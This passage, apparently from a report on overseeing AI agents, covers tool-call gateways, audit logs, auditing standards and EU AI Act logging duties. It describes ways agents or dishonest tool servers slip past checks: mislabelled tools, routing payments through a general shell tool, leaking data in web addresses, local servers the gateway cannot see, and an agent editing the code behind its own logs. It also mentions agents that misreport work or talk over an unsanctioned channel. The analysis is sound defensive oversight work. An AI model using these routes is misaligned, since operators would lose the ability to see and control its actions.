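If the gateway uses a server's labels to decide how closely to check it, a dishonest server will label its tools harmless. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, attackers who passed off final transfers as refundable pushed the company over its limit in 77% of runs. The agent can also affect how closely a call is checked, even without bad intent, because it picks the tool and writes the arguments. For example, it may make a payment through a general tool for running commands instead of the payment tool that the operator's rule covers.

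The operator should therefore keep the list that assigns calls to classes, with each entry tied to a particular server, version and tool. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, as in Waghmare and Sufi's, a call that matches nothing on the list goes into the most dangerous class it could belong to. A rule that moves a call to a less dangerous class should match a narrow form known to be safe, not just check that alarming words are absent. For example, a database command that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

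Even a call that only reads can leak private data if the agent includes that data in the web address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 attacks in which they could identify the harmful call. Asking for approval only before writes would have paused 18 of the attacks. A rule that also covered web requests made after the agent had read any data would have paused all 29 and added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

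The operator can look for sorting mistakes among the 700 reads in the example with one query of the ledger's change log. Any change by the tool server's account that matches none of the logged writes came from a misclassified call or from an action the server took without a request. The query can't show whether data has left the company, so the gateway has to block requests that would send data out.

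## Can gateway logs alone support oversight of high-stakes agents?

Besides blocking dangerous requests, oversight requires the people who answer for an agent, such as a finance director or an auditor, to find out afterwards what the agent changed and what they need to put right. People disagree about whether a gateway's log is enough for this, and some of the published arguments come from companies that sell one of the competing approaches.

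### The case for relying on the log

An agent can misreport its own work, but it can't edit a gateway log, which another program keeps on another machine. The gateway records calls to every tool server in the same format, so an investigator can follow an agent from the ledger to the mail service and the bank without learning three logging systems. Signatures can show that nobody has altered the entries. Logging also takes less work to set up than state checks, because a gateway covers a new tool from its first call, while a state check needs a postcondition for each tool and an account on each system.

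hoop.dev's *MCP gateways* is probably the closest published version of this argument. The company makes a proxy that records traffic to databases and other infrastructure, so it has a product to promote, although the code is open source. In its example, an agent deletes data from a production database at 2 a.m. The tool server's log shows a call to `run_sql`, but not which row the agent deleted, which database account it used or whether anyone approved the deletion. hoop.dev argues that the program that carries out an action shouldn't be the only one recording it, so its proxy sits on the connection to the database and records each command, the verified identity behind the session and the data returned.

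Such a recorder is one step closer to the effect than an MCP gateway. For INV-2207, the gateway logs "Invoice INV-2207 updated.", which the tool server composed. A recorder on the database connection would log the command and the database's own reply, such as the number of rows it changed. The log would then show when an update changed nothing, even if the tool server returned a fixed success message. It would also show a rollback on the same connection. But a company can install a recorder only on connections it controls, which rules out a vendor's server with its own database. The recorder would also miss anything the ledger's rules trigger elsewhere, such as an email to the supplier.

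A company that writes its own tools can get similar evidence from an ordinary gateway log. It could program `update_invoice` like this:

1. The tool changes the row in the ledger's main database, and returns an error unless the database reports exactly one changed row.
2. It commits the change, so that the database keeps it.
3. It reads the row again.
4. It returns the invoice number and the amount it found there, not the amount it had to write.

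The gateway then logs an amount that came from the system of record, so the tool server has already done the simplest state check. A separate check can still catch a tool server connected to the test ledger, a bug in the reading step or an overwritten INV-2208. Once spot checks have shown that such faults are rare, it is reasonable to rely on the log for routine corrections.

Zhou and colleagues note that when a developer builds both the agent and its tools, people usually assume that the tools' descriptions, replies and behaviour agree. MCP weakens that assumption because strangers can supply the tools, including their descriptions and replies. The assumption can also fail inside a company. If a coding agent maintains the code of `update_invoice`, it can change what the gateway will log, so the log is outside the agent's control only if the tool server is too.

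### What never reaches the gateway

The log entry for a call contains only what the server returned, however well the gateway protects the log. For example, the replies from `postmark-mcp` were true but didn't mention the stolen copy. A log can also be incomplete because some agent actions never pass through the gateway.

AuthZed's *Auditing and Logging MCP Server Activity for Compliance* describes the most obvious gap. Many tool servers run on the same computer as the agent and exchange messages with it through standard input and output (STDIO) instead of a network, so a network gateway has nothing to intercept. If a developer's agent changes a production database through such a server, the gateway does not log the change. AuthZed sells access-control software, so it has an interest in pointing out gateways' weaknesses, but anyone can confirm this one by running a local server.

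The gateway can miss effects in other ways too. The examples in this table are invented:

| Route | Example | What the gateway logs | What can close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local tool server | An agent on a laptop corrects an invoice through STDIO | Nothing | A relay on the laptop, or no ledger password there |
| Shell or direct network access | The agent writes a command that contacts the ledger itself | Nothing, or only the command's text | Network rules that allow no other route to the ledger |
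| Script | One command runs a program that corrects 4,000 invoices | One request and one reply | The ledger's own list of changes |
| Delayed effect | The agent changes a due date, and the ledger pays the supplier on Friday | The new date, but not the payment | A later look at the bank's records |

Agents may also find routes that nobody planned for. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated through an unsanctioned channel.

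Calls missing from the gateway log can matter more than false replies recorded in it. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes in a week, 980 of them through the gateway, and 0.5% of the logged successes are false. Checking all 980 perfectly would find about five errors but leave the other 20 changes unexamined.

A gateway log alone can't establish that it is complete, so the operator needs outside evidence. The operator can try to reach the ledger from the agent's machine without going through the gateway, which should fail. If each agent has its own account in the ledger, the operator can also draw 600 of the agents' changes at random from the ledger's change log and look for the matching gateway entries. If all 600 have one, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.5% of the agents' changes lack an entry.

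The sample for this test has to come from the ledger, because the gateway's log can't contain a call that the gateway missed. The test also fails if an agent uses an employee's login, since its changes then look like the employee's. It works only for systems whose changes the operator can list. The operator can't list uploads to unfamiliar web addresses, so the network has to block them.

hoop.dev argues that a recorder on the database connection keeps working even if somebody replaces the tool server or sends the agent to another gateway. That is true as long as the database accepts connections only through the recorder.

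### Who asked, and what may the log contain?

Gateway logs can also omit the person who made a request. AuthZed points out that many agents use one shared service account, so the log records the agent but not the employee. The sample entry for INV-2207 contains `accounts-agent` but no person, so an auditor can't tell from it whether a manager or an intern asked for the correction.

AuthZed proposes checking permission in a central system before each tool runs and keeping that system's decision as the official record. The record contains the person, the resource, the permission and the outcome of the check. It is good evidence that the employee was allowed to correct the invoice, but not that the correction happened, because the system writes the record before the tool runs.

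AuthZed also warns against logging complete requests and responses. A support ticket with a credit card number in it would spread that number through the company's log systems, and staff might later have to purge it from records designed to be permanent. The concern is legitimate, but a checking program needs the logged amounts to determine what the ledger should contain. A sensible compromise is to keep the fields the postcondition uses, such as the invoice number and amount, and mask the rest. hoop.dev's proxy similarly masks sensitive fields in the data it returns.

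### The log as an index

One view, between trusting the log and dismissing it, is that the log is mainly an index of what to check. A ledger row containing 1,240.50 doesn't show whether an agent was supposed to write that amount, or whether it wrote the row twice. The log records the request, the time and the claimed result. Without it, nobody could draw a random sample of an agent's successes, and nightly reconciliation would have no expected amounts to compare with the ledger.

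When the log serves as an index, an entry can be useful even if the server's reply is false. A program that compares the logged request with the ledger will find the wrong amount whatever the server returned. But the index has to be complete. A missing entry is worse than a false one, because even a false "updated" leads the program to the right row.

Using the log this way still requires someone to check the changed system directly, at least for a sample of calls. Computer scientists and auditors have both explained why, and both allow exceptions.

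### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers which functions a communication network should provide and which it should leave to the programs that use it. It argues that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the help of the application at each end. The network can offer a partial version of these functions, which may improve performance, but the applications still need to check at the ends.

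Their main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. The disk at A may return bad data, a program may make a mistake while copying, a processor or its memory may briefly fail, the network may lose or damage packets, and either computer may crash halfway. Making the network perfectly reliable removes only the network's own faults. A check at the ends covers nearly all of them:

1. A stores a checksum with the file, which is a short number computed from the contents.
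2. After the transfer, the program on B reads the copy back from B's disk and computes the checksum again.
3. B sends the result to A, which compares the two numbers.
4. If they match, the transfer counts as complete. If they don't, the program may start again from the beginning.

Saltzer and colleagues also describe a case at M.I.T. where programmers relied on the network instead. Computers called gateways connected several local networks, and each gateway verified a checksum when a packet arrived from the previous one. The programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was in a gateway's memory. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, which corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The files' owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old printed listings.

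A successful delivery doesn't show that anything happened afterwards. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the Internet, returned an acknowledgement for every message it delivered. These acknowledgements were of little use to applications because they didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. According to Saltzer and colleagues, only the target application can report that, by replying "I did it" or "I didn't".

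#### How far it applies to tool calls

The end-to-end argument works well against treating a gateway's "Successfully processed request" as proof of an effect, since that line is equivalent to the ARPANET's acknowledgement. Its application to the tool server's reply is less clear, because "Invoice INV-2207 updated." looks exactly like "I did it". How much the reply proves depends on which component is the end. If the tool server only passes commands to a ledger, the ledger is the end and the reply comes from an intermediate program. If the reply contains the row as the ledger holds it after the change, it is much closer to an end-to-end answer. The argument therefore supports relying on some in-house tools and checking most others.

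A gateway can't reliably prevent double payments. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a network can remove duplicates it created itself, but a request that an application repeats looks to the network like a new message. Similarly, when an agent pays an invoice again in a fresh call, a gateway can't reliably distinguish the repeat from a new payment. The agent's software has to mark the two calls as one intended payment, for instance by giving both the same idempotency key.

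Other parts of the argument carry over less well. A checksum specifies the desired result exactly and works for any file, whereas somebody has to write a postcondition for each kind of tool call. Retrying a file transfer is also harmless, unlike retrying a payment. Most importantly, the check relies on the program on B to read B's disk and report truthfully what it found. A dishonest program could compute the right checksum from the data in its memory and then delete the file. The 1984 paper is mostly about faults, not deceit. Rickard notes in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design* that Clark returned to the subject in 2000, when the Internet had many users who might not have others' interests at heart. If a tool server might be dishonest, the agent's operator has to read the far end directly, using the operator's own credentials.

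Some controls belong in the middle, between the endpoints. Saltzer and colleagues recommend that applications encrypt their own data, but they also see a use for encryption by the network, which can stop a misbehaving program from deliberately sending out readable information. The program can't be relied on to enforce that rule on itself. Limits on an agent's permissions belong in the gateway for the same reason, and a state check can't replace them.

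An intermediate layer that is only partly reliable also saves work. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only 37% of the time, and a file of 500 less than 1% of the time. Checking only at the end would then mean resending long files many times. Similarly, a gateway that rejects malformed calls and logs errors properly leaves fewer failures for state checks to find. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule. In one of their examples, a bank's regular audits find withdrawals from the wrong account and faults in the underlying data system. The bank may therefore do better with a cheap method that makes those faults rare than with an expensive one that eliminates them.

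### What auditors must test directly

Auditors face much the same choice as an agent's operator. They can test a company's controls, such as a rule that two people approve each payment, or they can test the figures themselves through "substantive procedures", such as comparing a recorded payment with the bank's records. For an agent, the gateway's rules and log correspond to controls, and a state check corresponds to a substantive procedure.

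Current rules don't let auditors rely on controls alone for the important figures. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022), the UK edition of the international standard ISA 330, requires auditors to carry out substantive procedures on every material type of transaction, balance and disclosure, even where they see little risk of an error (paragraph 18). Material means large or important enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. The American standard, PCAOB's *AS 2301*, has a similar rule for significant accounts, however low the auditor considers the risk that controls will fail.

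Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, which reproduces an older edition of ISA 330, gives the reason for the international rule. An auditor's assessment of risk is a matter of judgement, so it may miss some risks. An operator who uses estimates to decide which calls to check has the same problem, because the estimates leave out any fault that nobody thought of.

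The rule applies to classes of transactions, so auditors can test a sample rather than every transaction. They don't always have to examine individual items, because substantive procedures include analytical ones, such as comparing a year's payroll with the number of employees and their average pay. But for significant risks, which include every risk of fraud, auditors following AS 2301 should test details, such as the dates and amounts of particular transactions. ISA 330 requires tests of details only when the auditor responds to a significant risk with substantive procedures alone.

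Several other rules fit agents closely:

- Under AS 2301, asking people questions is never enough by itself to support a conclusion about a figure. A tool server's reply is much like an answer to such a question.
- Doing more of a test doesn't help unless its evidence is reliable and relevant. Reading 10,000 log entries instead of 100 gives no better information about whether the ledger kept the changes.
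- Auditors should make some of their tests unpredictable, for example by choosing smaller amounts than usual or arriving unannounced. An operator who checks only payments above $1,000 ignores this advice.
- Finding no errors in the figures doesn't show that the controls work. If 600 spot checks match, the server's replies were accurate, but the gateway might still let a forbidden payment through.

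ISA 330 also limits how long auditors can rely on old tests. They must retest a control if it has changed in a way that affects the earlier evidence, and otherwise at least once in every third audit. If the control addresses a significant risk, they must test it every year.

AS 2301 also gives some support for relying on logs, because it recognises that some information exists only in electronic form and that auditors may be unable to design a test of the figures that is sufficient by itself. The quality of the evidence then usually depends on the controls over its accuracy and completeness, so auditors have to test those controls. An agent's operator is in this position when a remote service offers no way to read back what it did. The log may be the best evidence available, but it becomes more convincing only if someone tests how its entries are produced.

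#### A rule under review

The international rule may soon disappear. In August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) proposed revisions to ISA 330 and two related standards. *Audit evidence & Risk response* (XRB, 2026), a consultation paper from New Zealand's standard setter, explains that the proposal would remove the requirement to perform substantive procedures on every material class regardless of risk. Auditors would instead rely more on a better risk assessment, document their reasons, and judge at the end whether the evidence is sufficient. XRB lists the work of documenting cases in which tests of controls alone are enough as a likely cost.

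The board is accepting comments until 15 December 2026 and aims to finalise the standards in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, 2026). The existing rule still applies for now, and the proposal doesn't change the American one. But an operator can't cite auditing as settled proof that direct checks are always necessary, because the board is moving towards something like the cost rule, in which the amount of checking depends on the risk. The old rule guards against mistakes in judging that risk.

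The same proposals would have auditors assess the reliability of information, considering its accuracy, completeness, authenticity, credibility and freedom from bias. Information would count as audit evidence only after an auditor had applied procedures to it. A signed gateway log does well on authenticity, but its accuracy depends on the tool servers and its completeness depends on which calls reach the gateway.

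#### Where the comparison with auditing fails

An auditor mostly works after the event and decides whether the accounts as a whole are right. If the auditor finds a large error before publication, the company can correct the accounts. An agent's operator may have to find an error before a payment goes out, because correcting the books afterwards doesn't recover the money.

Financial audits and agent oversight also judge the size of an error differently. In a company with billions in sales, an auditor can pass over a $50,000 error because it wouldn't mislead investors, but it is a serious failure of oversight for the department that paid the money to a stranger. The auditor's test, called materiality, is even less useful when an agent leaks a customer list, since the leak may never appear in the accounts.

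Sampling is harder to justify for agents' payments than in an audit, because each check costs less. Paying an auditor to test every payment by hand would be absurdly expensive, but a program can read a ledger row for about a cent, which is often cheap enough to check every payment. Auditors also work for a separate firm and follow rules on independence. When a company checks its own agents, the team that installed them may also run the checks, and that team has less reason to look hard for failures.

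### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules about logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk, a narrower category than "high-stakes". It includes systems that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that corrects supplier invoices probably falls outside it, however much money is involved.

Three articles are relevant to this question. A provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it.

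| Article | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs under their control, generally for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers must monitor the system and keep the logs under their control, generally for at least six months |

None of these duties applied to high-risk systems as of December 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU published an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 24 July 2026. The law entered into force three days later, just before the original deadline of 2 August. It postponed most of the duties in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contains all three articles, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The annotated text of the EU AI Act's *Article 12*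 gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as machinery.

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system's performance after its sale, and monitor its operation. It lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems that identify people at a distance. These systems' logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act doesn't specify which data other systems must record.

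These articles don't require anyone to compare a log with the system an agent has changed. Suppose an agent records a loan decision at a bank and the log shows "application approved", but the bank's database still lists the application as rejected. The bank could keep that log for six months, as the storage rule requires, without finding the mismatch. A provider or deployer would learn of it only through other work, such as monitoring.

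The Act comes closest to asking for evidence of effects in its monitoring requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee it. If they find a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The article leaves providers to decide whether to write state checks into the instructions, and deployers would have to run any that were included.

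Deployers only have to keep logs that the high-risk system generates automatically and that they control, and Article 19 of the EU AI Act sets a similar limit for providers. If a company buys its agent from one firm and its gateway from another, lawyers could argue over whether the gateway's log belongs to the high-risk system. A deployer who wants to be safe can keep the log either way.

Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, summarises two drafts, EN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC DIS 24970. The second would have logs contain error codes and messages, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, along with times and component identifiers. These fields are useful when a system detects an error. A false success produces no error code or retry, and VDE's summary mentions no independent confirmation of what the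 system did. A company could therefore meet such a standard even if its logs contained many false successes.

### What divides the positions

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different tool servers in mind. If a company runs its own server, spot checks can measure how common its bugs are, and between checks its replies are reasonable evidence of what happened. If a stranger runs the server, they may profit from a false reply, and then the log mainly records what they wanted the operator to believe. A vendor falls in between, since it may prefer sending a quick "accepted" to waiting for confirmation, and may be slow to report its own outage.

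People also make different assumptions about coverage. hoop.dev's argument is convincing for a single database that accepts connections only through a recorder, but much less so for a company where a hundred developers' laptops run local tool servers and hold database passwords. Better storage for the gateway's log would be a poor investment until the company removed those passwords. An operator who can show that every route passes through the gateway has much better reason to rely on the log, though the tools' replies must still be accurate.

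The remaining disagreement is about whether somebody can repair the harm after discovering it. Saltzer and colleagues mention telephone exchanges, whose designers didn't build special recovery for a fault that loses a single call, because the caller will probably dial again. Relying on the log is fine for many tool calls for the same reason. If a payment reminder never went out, somebody will notice the unpaid invoice and send another. But when nobody can undo an effect, neither the log nor a later check is enough.

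Whether to rely on the log or check the system itself matters most when there is little time left to prevent harm, such as when a supplier's account number is wrong just before a payment. A company that relies on the log will probably discover the error only when the supplier asks about the missing payment.
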